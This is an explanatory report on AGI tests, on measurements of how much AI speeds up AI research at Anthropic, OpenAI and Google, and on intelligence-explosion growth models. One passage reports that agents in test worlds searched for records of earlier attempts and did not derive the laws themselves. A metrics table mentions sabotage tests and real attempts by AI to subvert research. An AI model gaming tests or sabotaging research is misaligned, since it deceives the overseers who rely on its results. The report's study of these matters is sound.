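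Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a more practical version in February 2026. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, developers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive something like general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. If it could, Hassabis would call it AGI. This is a far higher standard than matching the median person, who would fail the test.

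Starting in 1911 makes the task much easier than starting before Newton. By then, Einstein had realized that a person in free fall does not feel gravity and had predicted that gravity bends light. Mathematicians had developed the geometry he would need. Astronomers had also measured a small drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not explain, which provided a way to check the result. The remaining steps were to recognize that these things belonged together and to work out the equations.

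Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can’t jump* (2026) that language models can't do the first part. He distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Deduction works out the consequences of given assumptions, induction finds a rule in many examples, and abduction proposes a new explanation for something puzzling. Zahavy accepts that a modern model could plausibly do the deductions if it started from Einstein's assumptions. But there was too little data to find those assumptions by induction, and he argues that models have no mechanism for abduction. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) makes a similar argument using Max Planck's proposal that energy comes in separate packets, an assumption that had no place in the physics of his time.

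### Models trained only on old text

Several teams have begun to test these claims. They have to train models from scratch, because telling a modern model to pretend it is 1911 does not reliably remove its knowledge of later events, as *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) points out.

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model on text from before 1900 and gave it observations that the physics of the time couldn't explain, including the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. Zhang (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, reports that the model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon. It mostly failed, imitating the language of old physics books without grasping how the phenomena were related. One version was trained further on such contradictions with reinforcement learning, according to its model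 card, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*. But Hla chose the contradictions knowing that they mattered, whereas physicists in 1900 had to work out which ones did.

The largest of these models is talkie, with 13 billion parameters. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) trained it on 260 billion tokens published before 1931, then showed it a few computer programs as examples, which did not exist then. It could write some new programs, but only single lines or small changes to the examples. Given a program that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places forward, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Models of this kind improve slowly but steadily at the task as they get larger.

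These systems are far too weak for a fair test. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, compared several of them on difficult multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren, where guessing would score about 25%:

| Model | Latest training text | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 billion | 22% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 24% |
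| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 28% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 36% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 28% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 52% |

Some of the questions require modern knowledge, which puts the older models at a disadvantage. But a system that barely beats guessing on school science won't discover general relativity, whatever the limits of its method. Luo and colleagues trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens, less than a five-hundredth of what Qwen3 had, and only 0.13% of them came from the collection of scientific papers. Scanning errors also make old text less useful for training. Levine and colleagues found that training on old books transcribed by conventional software was only 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions, or about 70% as efficient after simple cleaning.

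Later knowledge also gets into the training text through modern introductions and wrongly dated documents. Talkie could give details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. A success might therefore be due to leaked text, and a model might fail only because it is small. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues estimated that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Failures by such a model would be more informative, but it would still be well below current systems.

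Other tests avoid some of these problems. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes one in which a model had to choose which of two theories reinterpreted the evidence in a new way. The model, which OpenAI released in 2025, chose correctly 87% of the time when it could see the names of the theories. When the researchers disguised them, it did no better than chance overall, though it still chose Einstein's theory over its rival every time. This suggests that the model was mostly remembering the history of science. But the test had only five cases, and the model had only 20 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the best systems.

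Mullainathan and his colleagues trained a model on the orbits of simulated planets, all of which obeyed Newton's law of gravity. According to Zhang, the model learned something about the orbits but not the law, and in effect had a different, incorrect law of gravity for each planetary system. The experiment shows that learning to predict data does not guarantee learning the simple rule behind it. It does not show that a system that can write down theories and test them would make the same mistake.

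Virtual worlds with invented physical laws could provide a cleaner test, because the answers aren't in any book. The British research agency ARIA (2026) is testing AI agents in such worlds. In early runs, some agents looked for records of previous attempts instead of working out the laws themselves, so even these tests need to carefully isolate agents from such records.

### What follows if the barrier is real

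The strong version of the barrier, that AI can form no new concepts at all, already looks doubtful. AlphaZero learned without human games and found good strategies that experts had missed, although people had given it the board, the pieces and the goal. In May 2026, an AI result refuted a conjecture of Paul Erdős, and Mullainathan considers it a real conceptual advance. He thinks the system introduced some small new abstractions and did not merely search by brute force, but was still combining ideas from the existing literature.

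Human discoveries, such as general relativity, also combine existing ideas. A revolutionary abstraction may therefore differ from a small new one only in degree, in which case better systems would gradually close the gap. But the largest steps may instead need an ability that current training does not develop. No experiment so far distinguishes between these possibilities.

Genewein and colleagues reply that collectives could pass the bar even if no single system got past the barrier. Companies and research fields mostly apply and combine known concepts, and millions of fast copies could do a great deal of that. But more copies would not help much with a problem that requires a concept none of them can form, and the human experts in the DeepMind contest would have ten years to form it. If the barrier were absolute, collectives would probably surpass most large organizations at most tasks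 but still fall short in the parts of science that need new foundations. The bar requires victory on virtually all tasks, so whether collectives passed would depend on how much weight those parts had.

AI could also outperform experts without having concepts people would recognize. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) argues that AI in physics is repeating the history of science in reverse. Early programs extracted equations from data, while newer neural networks make accurate predictions without any explicit law. Accurate predictions may be enough for a company that wants a better battery, but a scientist who wants to know what happens far outside the existing data usually needs the law.

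### New methods that could help

Each of the main proposals for improving on current methods addresses a different weakness.

**Continual learning** would let a system keep what it discovers. In heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*, Hassabis says today's AI has a "goldfish brain". A scientist who works on a problem for ten years learns which approaches fail and which anomalies deserve attention, while a model with fixed parameters can only consult its notes. The main difficulty is that training a network on something new can damage what it learned before. Continual learning would also preserve false conclusions, so reliable checks would still be needed.

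**World models** predict how an environment will change in response to an action. A system could use one to test thousands of ideas before trying any in reality, which would reduce the need for real-world tests in fields with no equivalent of Lean. Zahavy hopes that physically consistent world models would also supply the sensory grounding for an Einstein-like jump. But if the model is wrong, a system that searches hard for good results will find plans that work only because of the model's errors, just as it would with a flawed grader. Mullainathan's planet example shows that a model can predict well and still be wrong about the underlying law.

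**Learning from interaction** would correct mistakes that a model can make when it learns only from records of what other people did. Suppose an engineer always replaces the faulty part of a machine because a colleague has told her which part is faulty. A model that studies only her actions may learn that whichever part an engineer replaces is the faulty one. When it later replaces a part at random, it will conclude that it has found the fault. If it could try repairs itself and check whether the machine worked, it would learn that the part it replaces isn't always the faulty one. Interaction also produces new data, which eases the shortage of text. It is quick in software and simulations, but physical experiments take time however fast the AI runs.

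According to Genewein and colleagues, most gains in algorithmic efficiency have come from many small changes. Forecasters can extrapolate those gains, but wholly new architectures or training procedures, such as the transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models, have been too rare to establish a rate. Putting a date on the next such breakthrough would also require describing it precisely, which is much of the work of inventing it.

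This uncertainty matters most to someone who thinks current methods will stall near human level, because their forecast depends on when a breakthrough arrives. It matters less if training on checkable problems also makes systems better at work that nobody can check easily. Researchers can test this now by training models only on mathematics and programming, having experts judge the models' research proposals without knowing who wrote them, and then carrying out the best ones. The case that a breakthrough is necessary would be much weaker if the proposals improved with each generation of models and the results bore them out, and stronger if only the mathematics and programming improved.

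## Measuring how much AI already speeds up AI research

Much of AI research is work that a computer can check. A program runs or crashes, and a change to the training procedure lowers the error or doesn't. Choosing which idea deserves a month of computing power is much harder to check, and people still do most of that. AI companies published many figures in 2026 on how far AI speeds up the whole process. The figures seem to disagree, mostly because they measure four different things:

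- the share of code that AI writes
- the share of research tasks that AI completes
- how much faster individual researchers work
- how much faster AI itself improves

An intelligence explosion depends on the last of these, which can be small while the others are large.

### How 90% of the code can mean 8% faster progress

The share of code written by AI has risen quickly at Anthropic and Google. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, AI generated 25% of Google's new code in October 2024, 50% a year later and then 75%, with people reviewing it.

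An invented example shows how little such a share may mean:

1. A researcher spends 10 hours of a 40-hour week writing code. She spends the rest reading results, deciding what to try, waiting for experiments and talking to colleagues.
2. AI now writes 90% of her code. She still has to explain what she wants and check what she gets, so coding takes her 4 hours instead of 10.
3. A week's work now takes 34 hours, which makes her about 18% faster.
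4. Suppose that algorithms improve 18% faster as a result. AI progress also depends on chips. If algorithms alone multiply effective compute by 3 each year, and better chips and higher spending multiply it by 3.75, algorithms account for about 45% of its growth, measured in doublings. Progress therefore speeds up by about 8%.

Even if coding took no time, a researcher who spends a quarter of her week on it would be only 33% faster, and progress would be only 15% faster. The result depends heavily on how much of the week goes to coding. An engineer who spent 32 hours of a 40-hour week on code, and saved 60% of that time, would be 92% faster.

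Counting lines also overstates AI's contribution because people ask for more code when it takes little effort to produce. A post from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive with AI writing 90% of the code, since much of that code would have very little value. A survey of Anthropic's staff, summarized in the company's *Societal Impacts*, gives some support to this. It found that 27% of their work with Claude was on tasks that nobody would otherwise have done, such as building convenient but inessential tools.

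The share of tasks that AI completes has a similar weakness. If AI takes over half of a team's tasks, but those tasks filled only a fifth of its time, the team becomes at most 25% faster. The remaining tasks then take up more of the team's week.

### Fourteen things to measure

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for companies, governments and outside researchers to track. They cover how much of the research is automated, how fast it progresses, and whether people can still supervise it, since AI might produce results faster than anyone can check them.

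| Metric | What it could show |
|---|---|
| AI scores on research tasks | Whether AI could do the work, before companies rely on it |
| AI alone compared with people and mixed teams | Whether people still improve the result |
| Tests with an AI told to sabotage research | How often the company's monitoring would catch it |
| Tests for cheating, sabotage and other misbehavior | How much supervision the AI needs |
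| Computing power needed to reach a fixed score | How fast AI is progressing |
| Staff surveys | Which teams and tasks gain most, in the staff's opinion |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Whether AI is helping to set the direction of research |
| How researchers spend their time | Which work people still do, and how much of it is checking |
| Defects in AI's finished work | How many errors get past different levels of review |
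| Real attempts by AI to subvert research | Whether the need for supervision is growing |
| Number of researchers and the spread of their performance | Whether AI is replacing staff, or helping some far more than others |
| Division of computing power | Whether more of it goes to running AI workers inside the company |
| Computing's share of research spending | Whether machines are taking over from labor |
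| List of actions AI may take without approval | How much independence the company gives it |

The fifth metric, algorithmic efficiency, comes closest to measuring progress itself. Much faster, sustained growth in efficiency would be one sign that automation was working, although a clever human idea could also be the cause.

Most of the other metrics are ambiguous on their own. Computing's share of spending could rise because AI does more of the research or because the company decided to train a larger model. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading the metrics together. If computing's share rose, the number of researchers fell and efficiency improved faster than before, automation would be a much better explanation than if only one of those changes had occurred.

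### Anthropic: a quarter of the work

In August 2026, AI did 26% of Anthropic's internal research work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier, according to the company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

To measure how much AI speeds up AI research, a company needs a list of the tasks involved. Anthropic and OpenAI have both used the list in Epoch AI's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_, which divides the work into six categories and more than sixty tasks. Epoch AI rated each task from 0 to 5 based on how much of it they thought current AI could automate.

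The rise from 1% to 26% in five months may look so steep partly because of the threshold Anthropic chose. If a task counts only once AI needs nothing beyond high-level supervision, a modest improvement can move many tasks past that threshold within a few months. The measure would have missed earlier progress on the same tasks, when AI still needed closer supervision.

If AI did that 26% of the work without taking up any of people's time, and nothing else changed, people would finish the remaining 74% about 35% faster than they would finish all of it. AI's help with the other 74% would increase this speed-up, while checking and low-value work would reduce it. This estimate is compatible with Anthropic's Risk Report from the same month. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said that AI made its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe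 that AI had doubled the research's speed.

### OpenAI: an automated intern

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, announced that the company had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". The company uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

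By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labor. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing power a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, or about $150,000 over a working year. The top tenth used more than $7,000 a day. In November, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) put the highest users at $23,000 a day.

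However, eight hours of an agent's work are not worth eight hours of a person's, and most of these figures measure inputs to research rather than progress. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025, but nobody thinks that research went 50 times faster. The spending is better evidence that agents help, because a company short of chips would be unlikely to keep paying for useless agents, but it doesn't show how much they help.

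OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and how long each would have taken a person. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the latest results:

| Estimated human time | Completed without help, March | Completed without help, October |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

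Success depended heavily on the kind of work, with a rate of 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. These rates cover only the work researchers chose to delegate. They would rise without any improvement in the agents if researchers learned to avoid tasks that agents fail at, and would understate improvement if researchers began delegating harder tasks. The September analysis also left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain.

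Demand for technical help is more modest evidence, but it is harder to inflate. OpenAI's researchers now post fewer requests in a main technical support channel, and one team has stopped holding office hours because so few people came. Agents seem to have removed a bottleneck in getting help. But high-level planning is still a very small fraction of what agents write, and people decide which results to pursue.

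### Google: no significant speed-up

Google reached a more cautious conclusion in October in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The report's two main findings on AI research are that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration" and that AI is automating some parts of the work while people remain involved.

Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google's production code, but a person steered or contributed to about 88% of code changes. Google's internal index of AI capability had also risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, and Google attributed this to more computing power and organizational investment.

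At the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18. Faisal (2026) notes in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the self-improvement loop runs on its own.

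Both statements can be true. A company may need more and more effort to keep improving at the same rate, so AI could do a large part of the work without raising that rate. Releasing models more often also doesn't necessarily mean improving them faster, since the four models may share most of their underlying research. The situation may also have changed in six weeks. But the October finding deserves more weight because the safety report included a measurement of the overall rate and the interview, as reported, did not.

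Google's figures are compatible with those of the other two companies. Its 88% leaves about 12% of code changes that nobody steered or contributed to. Anthropic's 26% is a share of research work and allows high-level supervision, while OpenAI's 46% is a success rate on one size of task. These percentages have different denominators, so no one can use them to rank the companies. The companies come closest to disagreeing when Anthropic reports "significantly faster" research and Google reports "no significant" acceleration. But Anthropic was describing the pace of its research, while Google was describing the whole process from idea to better model, which may not speed up even if one part does.

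### Experiments with developers

Researchers' impressions of their own speed are unreliable. In 2025, Becker and colleagues at METR ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced programmers who worked on large open-source projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each. They expected AI to reduce the time the tasks took by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had done so by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI.

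The first trial used models from early 2025, and its programmers may have had little to gain because they already knew the code. METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, estimated that programmers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less. Both estimates were uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many programmers left out tasks they were no longer willing to do without AI, and those were probably the tasks AI helped with most.

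The first trial gives us reason to distrust surveys. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* made this criticism of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, which relied partly on a staff survey. The review also objected to the survey's sample size, wording and coarse questions, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk.

METR has since tried another method, using Claude to estimate how long a piece of work should take. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research*, the estimates correlated with the time developers took. This is encouraging but isn't enough to measure a speed-up. If Claude's estimates were always twice the true time, the correlation would be perfect, and AI would appear to save half the time even when it saved none.

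No published trial has randomly assigned researchers at a leading AI company to work with or without the models of late 2026. Older trials studied other kinds of programmers, so they can't establish how much these researchers gain from AI.

### How long a task AI can finish

METR also measures AI's ability directly, by the length of the tasks it can complete. As Understanding AI explains, METR paid programmers to do the tasks and timed their work. One task, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, took about eight hours. METR then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length was about two seconds for GPT-2 and around three hours for GPT-5.

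According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, the length of tasks that AI can complete now doubles about every four months, compared with every seven before. Claude Opus 3 could manage tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 could manage tasks of 12 hours. Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, close to the longest that METR could measure without new tasks.

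Agents fail half their attempts at tasks of these lengths, so they can't be relied on to do days of research unsupervised. In March 2026, Chan and colleagues noted that the best model succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks of up to an hour and ten minutes. Even at that rate, an agent would complete twenty such tasks in a row only about 1% of the time. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, while research often begins with a vague goal and no agreed way to score the result.

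In a test closer to ordinary employment, Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, none met its standard for an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Task length is therefore a poor measure of how much faster research is going now, though it is a good early indicator of which research tasks AI may take over next.

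### From faster researchers to faster progress

Even if AI made every researcher four times as productive, it would be unclear how much faster AI would progress, because specialists' estimates of the researcher speed-up needed to double the pace of progress differ by a factor of eight.

Based on a survey of its technical staff, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. It estimated that doubling overall progress would require a gain of roughly 40-fold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts that the staff were really working four times as fast, and guesses that overall progress would double if each researcher worked five times as fast. It reads the model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as implying that doubling progress would require researchers to work about eight times as fast.

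The simple calculation used earlier gives 3.2 times, if algorithms improve in exact proportion to researchers' speed and chips keep improving as before. The other estimates are higher partly because faster researchers still have to wait for experiments. How much they have to wait affects how to interpret the companies' figures. A true fourfold gain would nearly double the pace of progress if the threshold is 5-fold, but would hardly matter if it is 40-fold.

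The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 sharply shortened the group's forecasts. Its main evidence was the group's own estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. An outside estimate avoids some of a company's incentives, but it depends on what the company has chosen to publish and, like the company's own estimates, on an uncertain conversion from faster work to faster progress.

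If Anthropic is right that its research is less than twice as fast with AI, the simple calculation implies that AI progress is sped up by less than about 45%. The time researchers spend waiting for experiments to run would lower that figure further. A speed-up of 10–30% would fit the companies' reports, and Google might easily fail to detect one near 10%.

### AlphaEvolve: a saving of 1%

In one case, a company has measured how much an AI system improved the training of its own successors. Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. It improves computer programs by repeating a short cycle:

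1. An engineer supplies a working program and an automatic way to score it.
2. Gemini models read some of the best versions so far and propose changes to the code.
3. The system runs each new version and scores it.
4. It keeps the promising versions as material for the next round.

Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to improve a piece of code that splits up large matrix multiplications during Gemini's training. The new version ran 23% faster on average, but it cut Gemini's total training time by only 1% because the original code accounted for about 5% of that time. AlphaEvolve also reduced the time engineers needed for this kind of work from months to days.

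Gemini had therefore helped make Gemini more efficient to train, which is recursive self-improvement in the narrow sense, but the gain was very small. When effective compute grows tenfold a year, a 1% saving equals about a day and a half of progress. It would take about 110 such savings a year to reach the usual threefold annual gain in algorithmic efficiency.

The engineers' time saved may matter more, because they could use it to look for the next improvement. But AlphaEvolve relies on fast checks that take little compute, while testing a new training method at full scale can take months and be very expensive.

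### Whether the capability index has bent upwards

If AI were speeding up progress substantially, new models should eventually improve faster than the earlier trend. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in November 2026, five points above the previous record. At the usual 14 points a year, that gap is about four months of progress. Epoch AI judged the score to be above the earlier trend.

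A comparison over nearly a year points the same way. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored about 154, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The gain since then was therefore 20 points, about 40% more than the trend. However, Gemini 3 Pro's score could plausibly have been anywhere from 151.5 to 158.4, so the gain could have been as small as 16 points even if the newer score were exact. Epoch AI also re-estimates the scores as results come in, which makes scores published a year apart harder to compare. The index has probably risen above its trend, but one year and one or two record models are not enough to show that the trend itself has changed.

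Even if the index had sped up again, the cause would be uncertain. It had already sped up once, by about 90% in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived. At that time AI wrote a small part of the code at Google and very little at Anthropic, so automated research can't have been the main reason. A new method that people discovered seems to have nearly doubled the rate of progress, which is a larger speedup than anyone can yet attribute to AI.

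### Other reasons for faster progress

Computing power is the most obvious alternative explanation. OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments each in August 2026, but the company notes that its computing power had also grown significantly since 2025. Larger models can also produce sudden jumps. *Over eight months of progress in two* suggests that Claude Mythos Preview may have done so well because it belonged to a new, larger class of model. If so, later models might return to a slower pace. The article also notes that companies may tune their models more heavily for the benchmarks they use internally, which would make a jump look larger on those benchmarks than in Epoch AI's tests.

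Hiring has a similar effect. If a company employs 30% more researchers, it will usually produce more code and run more experiments even if nobody works faster. Dividing by the number of researchers partly corrects for this, but OpenAI counts everyone in its research organization as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure, so the average could change just because the mix of staff did.

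Companies also choose what to publish. News that AI is speeding up research attracts investors and recruits, while a safety report that found strong acceleration could lead to demands for tighter controls. These opposing incentives may partly explain why executives' interviews sound more dramatic than formal risk assessments. Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several outside organizations monitor its metrics from inside the company. Independent access would help most if the evaluators, not the company, chose which results to release.

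Unreleased models can make AI progress look slower or faster than it is. A company might use its best model for research for months before selling it, and public scores would then lag behind actual progress. If the company later released several models close together, progress would appear to speed up suddenly, even though the work was done earlier. Dating each model by when its training finished would remove much of this distortion.

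A company could separate AI's contribution from these other causes by randomly giving some research teams the latest model and others the model from six months earlier, while keeping their staff and computing power the same. Few researchers would now agree to work without AI, but more might accept a slightly older model for a few weeks. The company would then compare how much each group reduced the computing power needed to reach a fixed score. This reduction is a better measure of progress than the amount of code written. The experiment would measure only the newer model's benefit over the older one, and small teams might need many weeks to produce a clear difference.

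Until someone runs such a trial, algorithmic efficiency is the best figure to watch. If it began to improve much faster than threefold a year while staff and computing power for experiments grew at their usual rates, AI would be a likely cause. If AI's share of the research kept rising from 26% towards 100% but efficiency improved no faster, AI would be replacing human effort without yet speeding up progress.

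## Estimating whether self-improvement speeds up or dies out

When AI does the research, each gain in efficiency also adds researchers, because the same chips can run more copies of the AI. But researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each one usually takes more work than the last. Progress speeds up if the supply of AI researchers grows faster than the work each improvement takes, and slows down if the work grows faster.

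Eth and Davidson illustrate this with an imaginary laboratory in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The laboratory has a fixed number of chips and one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the AI's efficiency, so the chips can then run two researchers. After that, each doubling takes either three times as many papers as the last (the steep case) or one and a half times as many (the gentle case):

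| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers, steep case | Months, steep case | Papers, gentle case | Months, gentle case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.75 | 6.75 | 0.8 |

In the steep case, which Eth and Davidson call a "fizzle", each doubling takes 50% longer than the last. In the gentle case, each takes 25% less time, so even an endless series of doublings would take only eight months. They call this a software intelligence explosion because it requires no new chips. If the number of papers exactly doubled each time, every doubling would take two months.

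### The growth model

The general version of this calculation comes from economics. Many economists favor what they call semi-endogenous growth models, which can explain why economic growth stayed roughly constant in the twentieth century while the number of researchers grew exponentially. The version for AI can be built in five steps:

1. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful AI work a given amount of computing power yields. Let E be research effort, such as the number of researchers.
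2. The speed at which A improves depends on both: rate of improvement = E^λ × A^(1−β).
3. Once AI does all the research, effort is computing power (C) multiplied by efficiency: E = C × A.
4. Substituting this into the second step gives: rate of improvement = C^λ × A^(1+λ−β).
5. Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate: C^λ × A^(λ−β).

Lambda (λ) measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work in parallel. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only 41% faster, for example because some of them duplicate one another's work. Beta (β) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If it is 0, the same effort yields the same percentage improvement every year. If it is 0.5, that percentage falls by about 29% each time efficiency doubles.

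If computing power is fixed, only A changes in the last step. When lambda is greater than beta, the growth rate rises with A, so growth is hyperbolic. When lambda equals beta, growth is exponential, and when lambda is smaller, growth slows down. The returns to research, r, are lambda divided by beta, so growth accelerates when r is above 1. On a steady growth path, r is also the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research input doubles.

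Some authors use r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. The threshold is 1 under both definitions, so the difference is easy to miss. But if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.2, r is 3 by the first definition and 1.4 by the second.

Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. With beta at 0.5, small differences in lambda have these effects:

| Lambda | r | Each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Total for ten doublings |
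|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 7% longer | 1.9 times the first | 13.9 times the first |
| 0.5 | 1 | The same | The same as the first | 10 times the first |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 7% shorter | 0.5 times the first | 7.5 times the first |

Near the threshold, a fizzle and an explosion therefore look much alike at first. Ten doublings of efficiency take less than twice as long when lambda is 0.4 as when it is 0.6. Those doublings multiply efficiency by about 1,000, which is equivalent to three years of growth in effective compute at the recent rate of tenfold a year.

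The length of the first doubling can matter more than lambda. Algorithmic efficiency usually triples each year, so it doubles about every seven and a half months. If automated research started at that speed, ten doublings would take almost five years even with lambda at 0.6. Eth and Davidson guess that a very large number of AI researchers would cut the first doubling to a month or two. Starting from one month, ten doublings would take about 14 months with lambda at 0.4. AI could therefore make three years' worth of progress in about 14 months even while progress was dying out in the model's terms, which means slowing down without ever stopping.

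With lambda at 0.6, the equation reaches infinity after about 15 times the length of the first doubling. As in Solomonoff's calculation, this means only that the equation must stop holding before then. Ord argues in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth that reaches infinity in a finite time is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, because the time taken by each cycle of the loop would have to shrink rapidly towards zero. He adds that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity. If successive doublings took a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, progress would keep accelerating, but the total time would increase without limit.

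### Estimating r from past research

Researchers can estimate r before AI does the research, because the second step of the model also applies to people. If efficiency has grown at a steady rate, the growth in effort must have just offset the growing difficulty, so r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. For computer algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson start from a median improvement of 28% a year on problems with large datasets. Effort, measured by programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States, grew by about 7% a year, which gives an r of about 4.

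They collected estimates for several fields. The first five in this table come from Epoch AI:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a method of optimization | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, by the amount of data needed | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |
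| Graphics chips of the kind used for AI, 2006–2022 | about 5 |
| Computer hardware over a longer period | about 7 |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of Epoch AI's five fields, but the 90% range for its r runs from 0.8 to 2.4, so self-improvement could either die out or speed up. The estimate is also based on the computing power needed to train a system, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the computing power needed to use one. Preliminary work at Epoch AI suggested that r was at least as high for language models.

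They then adjust these figures upwards. Also counting improvements beyond training algorithms, such as better tools and instructions for the finished model, might raise r by up to a factor of two. New abilities that efficiency measurements miss might double it again, so their best guess is between 1 and 4. But those estimates come from years when researchers had growing computing power for experiments, so Eth and Davidson lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed stock of chips.

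That final range depends at least as much on judgment as on data, because nobody has measured any of the adjustments well. The geometric mean of its endpoints is exactly the threshold, so Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives about even odds that improvements in software alone could sustain accelerating progress.

The measure of research effort can also decide the answer. Threefold annual growth in algorithmic efficiency is about 1.6 doublings a year. If research effort doubles each year, r is 1.6 and automated research accelerates, but if effort quadruples, r is 0.8 and automated research slows down. Epoch AI measured effort by the number of researchers in a field. Spending on computing power for experiments has often grown faster than the number of researchers, so counting it as effort too would usually give a lower r.

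Whatever r is now, it can't stay above 1 forever, because at the physical limit of what a set of chips can do, further research would achieve nothing and r would be zero. Eth and Davidson see no good reason why that limit should be just above human level. People are the first species on Earth intelligent enough to do science, and probably not the most intelligent possible. The first AI systems able to automate AI research will also most likely have used far more computation in training than a human brain uses by adulthood, so there should be considerable room for improvement. This is a good argument that the limit is some way above human level, but it doesn't show that r will stay above 1 until AI gets close to it.

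### Partial automation and research on chips

The model so far assumes that AI does all the research. If AI instead does a share s of the tasks and a fixed number of people do the rest, then in the simplest version effort rises with A^s, and progress accelerates only if s × r is greater than 1. With an r of 2, AI would have to do more than half the tasks, and with an r of 1.2, more than 83%. If r is 1 or less, progress wouldn't accelerate even with complete automation.

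This version assumes that doing more of the automated tasks can partly make up for doing less of the others. If all research needs some tasks that only people can do, those tasks limit progress until AI can do nearly all of them.

Improvements in chips can add to improvements in software. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) modeled an economy with several research sectors, in which automation sets off two feedback loops. In the technological loop, progress in one sector makes research more productive in others, and in the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

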